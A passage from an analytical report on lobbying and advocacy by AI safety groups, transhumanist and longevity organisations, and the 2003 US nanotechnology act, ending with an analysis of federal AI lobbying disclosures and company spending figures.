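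One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that funders had a conflict of interest. The reader argued that most big funders in the field have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do, so the better a group is at slowing AI down, the harder it will find fundraising. But the reader wasn't confident that this explained CAIP's trouble. Tallinn doesn't fit the theory well, because he invested in Anthropic and still funded CAIP.

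CAIP's budget was about $1.6 million a year, which is small for a group trying to cover all 535 members of Congress. It had no dues-paying members to support it when a few patrons lost interest. A 2026 survey of AI safety groups would miss CAIP because it had closed, and Walker's survey likewise missed groups that no longer existed.

### Placing fellows in government

One way to influence an office is to supply its staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, recruits people who understand AI or biotechnology and trains them in how government works. It then helps them find a place in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, and funds their time there, so the host gets an expert for free. This is close to the "legislative subsidy" that Hall and Deardorff described, except that the expert works inside the office.

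In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices and agencies working on AI rules. Critics quoted in the article said the network was steering Washington's attention towards speculative future disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said that licensing rules for advanced AI could protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

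Horizon replied that it pursued no particular policy agenda, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and had fellows with a range of views. This addresses the charge that it selects believers, but a programme funded and advertised by people worried about catastrophe could still attract applicants who share the worry, even without screening. Better evidence would come from comparing the bills and hearing questions of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that didn't.

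The AI industry has used the same method. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in the Senate.

The coverage may have cost the safety groups money. A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought that articles linking advocates to their funders had made high-profile donors warier of federal policy work, but did not know whether this had affected CAIP.

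### Drafting bills

CAIP's main product was a complete bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024. The revised version of April 2025 would require private auditors to examine the most advanced AI systems. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found an audit inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales, so that officials knew who was accumulating the chips. Groups of people who together lost at least $1 billion in an AI disaster could sue. The revision relied more on private auditors and less on officials than the original, to appeal to Republicans.

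The group then took these ideas to congressional staff. Few offices would adopt a whole bill from a small nonprofit, but some would accept a paragraph for their own bills. Green-Lowe reported that three offices accepted edits that would have made a difference to safety, for example by giving a safety office more power or keeping its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed.

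Green-Lowe declined to name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms. That is a fair reason, but without the names, outsiders can't compare the drafts and judge whether the edits mattered. The norms also make it hard for a group to impress a donor with its best work.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that ControlAI had drafted. He introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI had also hired parliamentary lawyers to help write an AI bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*.

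### Briefing legislators

ControlAI has published more numbers about its briefings than any other group. Its staff write to legislators they have never met and ask for a meeting. At the meeting, they explain the risk of extinction and ask the legislator to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament through a debate, a question or an amendment.

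ControlAI (2026) reports that it briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices between the end of 2024 and March 2026. In Britain alone, it reports briefing more than 150 parliamentarians since November 2024. The US briefings were mostly with staff. By May 2026, ControlAI had met only 18 members of Congress, with little more than one full-time person doing the work.

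The most detailed assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, comes from allies of the group. lgonza, who wrote it with a co-author, is a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. The assessment declares this conflict of interest. It counts 125 signatories in Britain by May 2026, after 16 months of work by about three full-time advisers. Nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment ranks ControlAI among the fastest of nine British campaigns, at about 94 parliamentarians a year.

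The ranking depends heavily on who counts as a parliamentarian. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign which lgonza rates as about half as fast as ControlAI, won over 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. ControlAI still did well for a campaign that started with no contacts and an issue few MPs had heard of, but it didn't sign up MPs unusually fast.

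The statement says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, which is a bold thing for a politician to sign, but it asks the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A Labour MP who signed was therefore supporting something the party had already promised. ControlAI itself wants a prohibition on superintelligence, and its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes raising the prohibition later, once legislators understood the issue. The 125 signatures therefore can't be counted as support for a ban.

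Some effects in Parliament are easy to confirm. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the campaign.

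Showing that the briefings caused these things is much harder. ControlAI says its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, but AI was constantly in the news, and legislators there might have held hearings anyway. Legislators who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so the rate of nearly one in two would not hold for the rest of Parliament. A group could get a much better estimate by choosing at random which legislators to approach first, then comparing what they said and did with what legislators still on the waiting list said and did.

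CAIP's published record has the same gap, because its counts of 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 media appearances in under two years all measure effort. Green-Lowe thought a better sign was that senior staff often came back to ask for advice. This suggests they found the group useful, but they could equally have wanted free help with bills they had already decided to write.

### Open letters and protest

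In October 2025, FLI followed the 2023 letters with a more demanding one, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. FLI kept the text to one sentence so that people who agreed on little else could sign it. It collected hundreds of prominent signatures before publication and released them all at once, along with an opinion poll. It then opened the statement to the public, and tens of thousands of people signed within days.

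The first signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. This range made news and showed politicians in both parties that they would not be alone in supporting the statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, but they did not sign this statement, which would have stopped some of their work.

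A letter can also be useful long after the news coverage ends. ControlAI's statement for British politicians opens by citing the 2023 warning, so a legislator who signs it can point to Nobel Prize winners and AI executives who had already said the same thing.

Protests usually need a specific complaint. In 2025 PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Dozens of protesters held a mock trial outside the company's London office in June. PauseAI then took the complaint to Parliament, and 60 British politicians signed an open letter to the company in August. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The protest gave PauseAI a story to take to politicians, though it is unclear whether they would have signed without it.

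### Halting development or backing a developer

By 2026 the groups disagreed openly about what to ask for. ControlAI, FLI and PauseAI wanted to stop companies from building superintelligence, at least until somebody could show it was safe. CAIP had refused to ask for this. Green-Lowe accepted that an enforced global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits. But he said that mentioning one to congressional staff tended to produce "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting, while proposing audits got the group invited back.

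ControlAI talks about extinction from the first meeting and often wins support, which seems to contradict this, but the two groups worked in different conditions. ControlAI worked mainly in Britain, which has no company of OpenAI's size to protect, and it asked for regulation before it asked for a ban. Green-Lowe was also writing in May 2025, when far fewer American politicians had heard the argument. CAIP's bill would at least have made a later pause easier, because the government would have known where the large data centres and chips were.

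Other advocates prefer to work with the developer they trust most, which is usually Anthropic. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever campaigners say, so it matters that a cautious company is among the leaders and is willing to fund a campaign for regulation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed plan from any AI executive for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Under the plan, outside evaluators would have desks, badges and laptops inside the leading companies. The US government would help coordinate the companies and seek agreements with other countries, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting the evaluators in.

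Opponents reply that a company can support a slowdown for years while it builds the next model, and that Anthropic's reputation makes it easier for worried researchers to join a company that is racing the others. Both sides can cite Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, which is more than most companies have promised but still leaves Anthropic to decide whether to stop. The best test would be whether Anthropic accepts a binding rule that lets someone else decide.

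*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) emphasises that the debate has more than two sides, and groups can move between them. The Alliance for Secure AI began with fairly moderate demands, such as limits on chip sales to China and freedom for states to pass their own AI laws. On 12 November 2026 it joined Public Citizen and two other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the target more narrowly, as systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

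The plaintiffs used the companies' own warnings about AI as evidence against them, including Anthropic. If they won, the court would stop the main work of Anthropic, which helps fund Public First Action, another part of the same movement.

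## Transhumanist, life-extension and nanotechnology groups

Transhumanist organisations are older than nearly all the AI safety groups, but most have done little or no lobbying. They ran conferences, published journals and debated the future. Most of the life-extension groups that do lobby were formed after 2020. The best available test of the movement's influence is nanotechnology, where its ideas came closest to receiving substantial public funding. Congress authorised $3.7 billion for the field in 2003.

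### Educational bodies and parties

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. The World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, became a 501(c)(3) charity in 2002. Its annual revenue ranged from $27,492 to $435,114 in the filings from 2017 to 2025 collected in ProPublica's *Humanity Plus Inc*. It generally spent what it received, and in June 2025 it had $12,943 left. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, took no salary that year. Cause IQ's *Humanity Plus* lists no employees and describes online classes, a longevity conference in South Africa and support for computer education in Ethiopia, none of which is an attempt to change a particular law.

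The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) was more likely to lobby, because Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded it in 2004 to work on public policy. According to ProPublica's *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc*, it took in less than $50,000 in every year from 2012 to 2019. Donations then increased, and it ended 2025 with about $900,000 in assets. But since 2023 it has filed its tax returns as a private foundation, usually a sign that a charity has too few donors, and US law imposes a penalty tax on most lobbying by private foundations. The institute spends its money on a free academic journal and on research with the University of Massachusetts Boston, including work on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should test anti-ageing drugs.

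Political disagreement also hindered the transhumanists. Libertarians wanted the government to leave technology alone, while Hughes and other social democrats wanted it to make enhancement available to everyone. The two sides fought over the World Transhumanist Association in 2004, and Hughes says that libertarians had pushed the left off its board by about 2009. Both sides agreed that laws should not hold back technology, but this gave them little to ask of Congress, because there were hardly any laws against enhancement to repeal.

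The journalist and novelist Zoltan Istvan founded the US Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and ran for president under its name in 2016, touring the country for four months in a bus shaped like a coffin. He was not on the ballot in any state and received 95 write-in votes. The party's candidates in 2020 and 2024 didn't get on any state's ballot either. The party had about 880 members in May 2018 and reached 1,000 that July, 704 of whom could vote in the United States.

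Istvan did better as a Libertarian, though his total was still small. He won 14,462 votes in the 2018 primary for governor of California. In spring 2025 he entered the 2026 race for governor as a Democrat, with a platform of basic income, AI policy and household robots, but he withdrew before the primary because he wasn't competitive. The difference between 95 votes and 14,462 is mostly due to having his name on the ballot, so it is weak evidence of how voters feel about transhumanism.

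Germany is a fairer test because small parties can get on the ballot more easily there. In 2015 the biochemist Felix Werth founded a party whose only policy was more public research on the diseases of old age. It later renamed itself the party for rejuvenation research. It won about 0.2% of the German vote in the 2019 European election and 0.1%, or roughly 49,000 votes, in the 2021 federal election. That is far more than Istvan ever got, but the party won no seats and fell short of the 0.5% needed for state funding.

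These campaigns did get press coverage. Roland Benedikter, a political scientist, named the founding of the American party as one of three reasons transhumanism entered the mainstream in 2014. But a party that has no seats and no realistic chance of making anyone else lose one gives legislators little reason to adopt its policies.

### The longevity lobby in Washington

The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI) is the only one of these organisations that looks like an ordinary Washington lobby. ProPublica's *The Alliance For Longevity Initiative* shows revenue of $657,286 in its first full year, $492,831 in the year to May 2024, and $915,062 in the year to June 2025. About half of its spending that year went to pay.

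A4LI's 2024 return showing revenue of $155,110 covers only June, because the group had just moved the end of its financial year from May to June. Siviq's report that revenue fell by 75% that year is therefore misleading. June's revenue was about three times the monthly average for the the previous year implied by Siviq's figures.

The same return is also the best source on who funds the group. Membership dues came to $1,305, less than 1% of that month's revenue, and nearly all the rest was donations. Cause IQ's profile of the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives lists grants from the Methuselah Foundation, which funds longevity research, and from two other ageing charities. The group says it represents nearly 50 biotechnology companies, research institutions and venture firms, but they can have paid little in dues, whatever else they contribute. A4LI (2026) announced that an executive of the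 drug developer BioAge Labs joined its board in February 2026.

A4LI has hired at least four lobbying firms. In its earliest known contract, it paid the law firm Cohen & Gresser $5,000 in the second quarter of 2022 to monitor plans for ARPA-H, a new federal agency for ambitious medical research (U.S. Senate, 2022). The contract ended that May. A4LI hired the law firm Polsinelli in March 2023 and Moran Global Strategies a year later. Moran's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists a former chief of staff to two congressmen as the lobbyist and requests for longevity funding as the subject. By early 2025, A4LI was paying a fourth firm, Novel Strategies, $20,000 a quarter. Four firms in about three years is high turnover, since lobbying depends on personal relationships, but a small group might hire lobbyists only when it can afford them.

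Most of its federal requests concern the FDA or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A group in Congress for longevity science | Formed in 2023 and relaunched in April 2025 |
| An FDA pathway for longevity treatments | Still a lobbying request in 2025 |
| More NIH money for the biology of ageing | Still less than 1% of the NIH budget |
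| A new NIH institute for longevity | Proposed in June 2024; a later petition asks for joint programmes between existing institutes |
| A California programme to fund healthspan technology | A resolution in 2026, with no money attached |
| Licensed clinics for experimental treatments in Montana | Law signed in May 2025, rules adopted in July 2026 |

The first result was the Longevity Science Caucus, launched by co-chairs Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, and Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat. A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest, and it can't pass or block anything. A4LI's *Announcing the Formation of the Longevity Science Caucus* says that A4LI led the effort and lists the aims as more funding, simpler regulation and longer healthy lives. A4LI (2025) later welcomed the caucus's relaunch, which happened partly because House rules require such groups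 to register again in every new Congress. Lobbyists can still use a caucus to identify which offices to help, and according to Hall and Deardorff's theory, they should start with friendly ones.

Federal funding for the basic biology of ageing has hardly changed. *Longevity Gets Political at an Unprecedented DC Event* put it at about $300 million a year. A later petition, A4LI's *Realigning for Impact*, gives the budget of the responsible NIH division as $346 million, and inflation could account for much of the difference. The petition proposes that the division share research costs with the institutes for particular diseases, with a named budget line for each joint programme. This is cleverer than asking for a new institute, because existing ones, such as the cancer institute, would have a reason to defend part of the money.

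Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries, who founded the Vitalism movement, argue that death is humanity's central problem. Their work is advocacy rather than lobbying, because they try to win over rich and influential people before asking for particular laws.

### Montana

The longevity lobby's clearest success came in Montana, a state with about 1.1 million people. American "right to try" laws let patients take drugs that have passed only Phase I trials, which test safety in a small number of people and usually reveal little about whether a drug works. The federal law, passed in 2018, covers patients with life-threatening illnesses, while Montana's SB 422 of 2023 extended access to everybody. Marginal Revolution's *Montana Bucks the FDA, Establishes Biotech and Longevity Hub* (2025) quotes an advocate who says the law then went largely unused because nobody knew how liability, payment and insurance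 would work.

SB 535 was meant to fix this. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it after both chambers passed it with bipartisan support, as A4LI (2025) announced on 12 May 2025. It made Montana the first state to license experimental treatment centres, which can offer, and charge for, nearly any experimental drug made in Montana. The Montana Code Annotated's *Licensure of experimental treatment centers* requires the health department to decide on a complete application within 90 days. The department proposed 25 detailed rules in April 2026, and *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (Norton and Chan, 2026) summarises them for businesses. The department issued its notice of the final version on 24 July (Montana DPHHS, 2026).

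Each centre must use a review board whose members have no conflict of interest involving that centre. Developers pay $12,500 to have a treatment reviewed, according to *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*. The first board belongs to a company under Infinita, the investor Niklas Anzinger's business. Anzinger also runs a private community in Honduras with its own gene therapy clinic. He said "I have no ties to Montana" in MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026).

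*Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* lists the board's five members: a Montana oncologist, a libertarian bioethicist who defends self-medication, and three people well known in the longevity field. Anzinger says they decide independently of Infinita, which pays them a flat fee. The flat fee removes any reward for approving a particular drug. But Infinita found the members through its own network, and developers are unlikely to keep paying $12,500 to a board that turns most of them down. A state-appointed board would have been a stronger safeguard.

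The first approval, given by early September 2026, was for a combination of sound and an antihistamine to reverse hearing loss, according to Reason's *Montana is trying to break the FDA's monopoly on experimental treatments* (2026). Hearing loss is common in old age, but treating it is not the same as treating ageing.

It is hard to judge how much credit A4LI deserves, because it says only that it contributed to state legislation. It also had help from an older campaign by the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank that had been promoting right-to-try laws across the country since 2014. The longevity groups widened an existing law that politicians liked. They also picked a good venue, since a state legislature can open a local route around the FDA while Congress does nothing. Federal lobbying reports don't cover lobbying of state legislatures, so they omit A4LI's biggest victory.

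### Nanotechnology and the 2003 Act

Life extension and nanotechnology share some history. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build almost anything by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Such machines might repair human cells and reverse ageing, which made the idea popular with the Extropians. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for the technology. A4LI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 list a Christine Peterson as a director.

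Foresight reached politicians early. Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore in 1992. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated research across federal agencies and had about $460 million in its first year. By then "nanotechnology" had become popular with funders, and most scientists no longer used the word in Drexler's sense but for any work on structures up to about 100 nanometres across, such as new coatings, catalysts and computer chips.

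Many of those scientists also had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler. He had warned that self-replicating machines might escape and consume the natural world, a scenario he called "grey goo". In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, cited this danger in *Wired* to argue that researchers should give up some technologies. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading supporter of federal funding, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's machines could never work, which would mean there was no reason to fear them or to fund them.

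On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology while considering H.R. 766, a bill to write the National Nanotechnology Initiative into law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told members that progress was accelerating and that a ban would only drive dangerous work underground, so Congress should fund defences. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Of the other two witnesses, the chemist Vicki Colvin wanted research on whether nanoparticles harmed health and the environment, and the political theorist Langdon Winner wanted panels of ordinary citizens to discuss the technology.

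Peterson's request succeeded at first. In May, the House voted 405 to 19 for a bill that included a study of molecular manufacturing. The House and Senate then agreed on a final text, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed on 3 December.

| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
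| Main question | Whether it is technically feasible | Whether self-assembly can make materials and devices at the molecular scale |
| If the answer is yes | Estimate when it might be commercial and recommend a research agenda | No further task |
| Money authorised | About $2.4 billion over three years | About $3.7 billion over four years |

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into an ordered structure, as they do in a crystal or a soap film. Chemists already knew that this worked. Drexler instead proposed machines that would put molecules where an engineer wants them, and under the new wording the study did not have to address whether such machines could work.

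Foresight's supporters blamed the changes to the bills on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association founded in 2001 for nanotechnology companies and their investors. Its director, Mark Modzelewski, was openly contemptuous of Drexler's ideas and said that Congress had no interest in them. The Alliance's members also had a strong interest in keeping the public from associating their products with grey goo. However, Smalley's allies among scientists had the same motive, and the texts of the bills don't show who asked for the changes.

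The Act authorized the $3.7 billion for ordinary research and reserved none of it for molecular manufacturing. It assigned about $1.73 billion to the National Science Foundation and $1.46 billion to the Department of Energy. The standards agency, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency shared the remaining $490 million or so. These figures were ceilings, and Congress set actual spending in separate yearly bills.

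The futurists did influence the text. The Act requires the programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" and in making people more intelligent. It also ordered a study of responsible development that covered self-replicating machines, and it includes Winner's citizens' panels as one way of consulting the public. Concerns like these were easy to include, since a clause about superhuman AI took no money from any laboratory.

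*A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 study, examined Drexler's proposal. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the manufacturing he proposed might become, and it recommended funding researchers who could support the theory with experiments. The study treated the proposal more respectfully than Smalley had, but it appeared after Congress had allocated the money, and no large federal programme followed.

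### Explaining the weak results

A shortage of members explains the election results but little else, because a few people can lobby successfully without a large membership if they have a clear request and the money to keep pressing it. The NanoBusiness Alliance had no mass membership, most AI safety groups have none, and Anzinger had no constituents in Montana.

The lack of an industry with revenue explains more. No regulator has approved a drug for human ageing, so no company has profits from one to spend on lobbyists. The companies around A4LI are mostly trying to develop their first products, and the group depends on donors, as Walker's survey would predict. Foresight was in the same position in 2003, since nobody was selling molecular manufacturing. Most of the NanoBusiness Alliance's members also had little revenue, but their interests matched those of universities and national laboratories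 that already received federal money. Montana's clinics may slowly change this for life extension, because they can charge patients and would lose that income if the law were repealed.

Opposition mattered most in nanotechnology, where respected scientists said that the central idea was impossible. Opposition to life extension is harder to find. In October 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President Bush, published *Beyond Therapy*, a report sceptical of efforts to extend the human lifespan, but there was no large longevity bill in Congress for it to help defeat. In practice, A4LI's opponents are the others seeking money from a limited NIH budget, most of whom have probably never thought about A4LI.

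The best-supported explanation is that other lobbies pursue much of the same research under more politically acceptable names. The Alliance for Aging Research, a mainstream health advocate, had revenue of $5.36 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Alliance For Aging Research*. That is nearly six times A4LI's revenue in its best year. Patient groups campaigned for stem-cell funding to cure particular diseases. The biggest gain came from the campaign against Alzheimer's disease, which legislators can support without taking a position on whether people should live to 150. During that campaign, yearly NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from about $450 million in 2011 to well over $3 billion.

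Transhumanists can't take credit for those gains, since the Alzheimer's campaign would have gone ahead without them. But the gains do weaken the case for donating to a longevity lobby, since Congress already funds some of the research that its donors want. A4LI answers that curing one disease leaves an old person exposed to the next, so a government has its priorities wrong if it spends generously on each disease and little on the biology behind them. That may well be right, but so far only A4LI lobbies for research on that biology, while patients and their families lobby for research on individual diseases.

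## What lobbying disclosures show

Federal lobbying reports are the best public record of who pays to influence Congress and the White House on AI, but two careful analysts can get quite different totals from the same forms.

### From filings to counts

Every quarter, each organisation with its own lobbyists files a report, and each lobbying firm files one for every client. Each report gives a single sum of money for the quarter and has a page for each issue area. Filers pick the issue areas from a fixed list that includes taxes, trade and defence but not AI. Those who lobby on AI mention it in a free-text box under a broader heading, so analysts have to find it by keyword search.

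Allegiance Strategies (2025), a Virginia consulting firm, filed a typical small report. It received $30,000 in the third quarter of 2025 from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and biosecurity. The firm chose "Science/Technology" as the issue area and named one lobbyist, who contacted the House and the Senate. The report mentions AI research and lists more than twenty bills. Most are from the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025, so they could no longer pass. Somebody probably copied the list from an old report and added a few new bills at the end. A bill's appearance in a filing is therefore weak evidence that anyone lobbied on it that quarter.

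A search for "artificial intelligence" would find this report and add one lobbyist and one client to the totals. Counting gets harder when clients share lobbyists, because ten companies that hire the same person make one lobbyist, ten clients and ten lobbyist-client pairs. One client can also appear in several reports. ARI files its own and has hired at least four outside firms, and the Clerk of the House requires each firm to register separately for each client. Spelling also causes small errors, and ProPublica warns that its lobbying database may list a person twice if the filings spell the name differently.

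Differences in search terms are probably the biggest reason that counts of AI lobbying clients vary. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 1,024 clients that lobbied on AI in 2025. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 774, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Public Citizen also searched for data centres, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and large language models, while OpenSecrets describes the lobbying reports it used only as mentioning AI.

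The figures for earlier years fit this explanation. OpenSecrets' growth rate implies about 148 clients in 2020, less than half of Public Citizen's 315. The extra terms would have mattered more then, when fewer companies used the phrase "artificial intelligence" for what they were building. Public Citizen also counted some subsidiaries together with their parent companies, such as Waymo with Google, which lowered its count and narrowed the gap.

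### A quarter of all federal lobbyists

Public Citizen's count barely moved from 2020 to 2022 and then rose steeply.

| Year | Lobbyists on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist-client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
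| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

Nearly all the growth came from new clients. The average client's team of AI lobbyists grew only slightly, from between five and six in 2022 to about six in 2025. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres grew fastest, from 68 to 406.

Some of the increase comes from a change in how lobbyists describe their work. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. More than half of the increase must therefore reflect a change in what lobbyists worked on or how they described it. The OpenSecrets analysis gives examples from the defence industry, including Lockheed Martin, which listed AI on the same line as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 aircraft. A company that lobbies the Pentagon to buy its drones counts as lobbying on AI, even if it has no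 position on regulating chatbots.

Corporations and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest, and AI safety groups were a small part of that. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on AI, with 91, followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or their associations.

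The companies and trade groups behind the 82% may want different things from AI policy. Software companies made up less than a third of the corporate pairs, and the rest included Netflix, Walmart, the American Hospital Association and weapons makers. A film company may want AI developers to pay for copyrighted work, and a hospital may want to stop insurers from using AI to refuse claims. Some AI developers want more regulation of AI. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their study only counts lobbyists. Public Citizen itself campaigns for Congress to regulate AI, though its numbers match the method it describes.

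By the study's count of lobbyists, AI would have ranked fourth among the issues that OpenSecrets tracks in 2025, behind the federal budget, taxes and health, and ahead of energy and nuclear power. The study warns that the counts aren't directly comparable. OpenSecrets uses the headings that filers choose, whereas the AI count includes anyone who mentioned AI under any heading. A similar word search for "nuclear" or "biotechnology" would presumably find lobbyists who filed under defence, trade or agriculture.

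The count of AI lobbyists also includes those working for older industries. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, had 38 lobbyists who worked on AI, more than Nvidia's 28. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, had 30.

### What the companies spend

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024.

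Anthropic spent about $3.4 million on lobbying in 2025, an estimate based on several sources. It spent $1.01 million in the third quarter, according to Legis1, and $1.1 million in the fourth, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reported that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, which puts the first half of 2025 at about $1.2 million or slightly more. The 2025 total must also be below $3.53 million, because Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

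The AI developers' lobbying spending has kept growing in 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta spent $5.99 million that quarter. In the next quarter it spent $5.9 million, still the most of any big technology company, according to Semafor's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

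*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, gives a larger total. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year before. By POGO's count, they had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

These figures don't match the others. If $7.5 million is 23% more than the second-quarter total, that total was about $6.1 million, but the three companies' figures in Stan's article add up to only $4.42 million. The headline of 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) gives nearly $6 million for the third quarter.

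Double counting may be the reason. A company with its own lobbyists should include payments to outside firms in its report, and those firms report the same money as income, so adding the reports together counts the fees twice. Whatever the cause, POGO's growth rates are safer to use than its dollar totals, provided it used the same method each time.

### What the AI safety groups spend

ARI is the largest spender among the AI safety groups with usable figures. It reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Legis1 puts its lobbying spending since April 2024 at $2.81 million, a total that appears to run to the end of 2025. If ARI spent similar amounts in the second and fourth quarters of 2024, it spent about $0.7 million that year and about $2.1 million in 2025.

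That is an upper estimate, because the Legis1 total may count twice the $980,000 that ARI paid to three outside firms. If it does, the figure for 2025 falls to about $1.1 million. Legis1's running totals also contain errors. For the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), one Legis1 page lists $483,720 for nine reports, and a later one lists $531,720 for eight.

Figures for single quarters are more reliable. CAIP reported $77,591 in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 for the second, about $152,000 in total, before it ran out of money. Its running costs at the time were $133,000 a month. So a group that existed to lobby Congress, and used no outside firms, reported just under a fifth of its costs as lobbying. The rest presumably went on things like drafting, research, events, fundraising and staff who didn't meet the legal definition of a lobbyist.

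| Organisation | Lobbying in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Reported total |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | Reported total |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million | Reported total |
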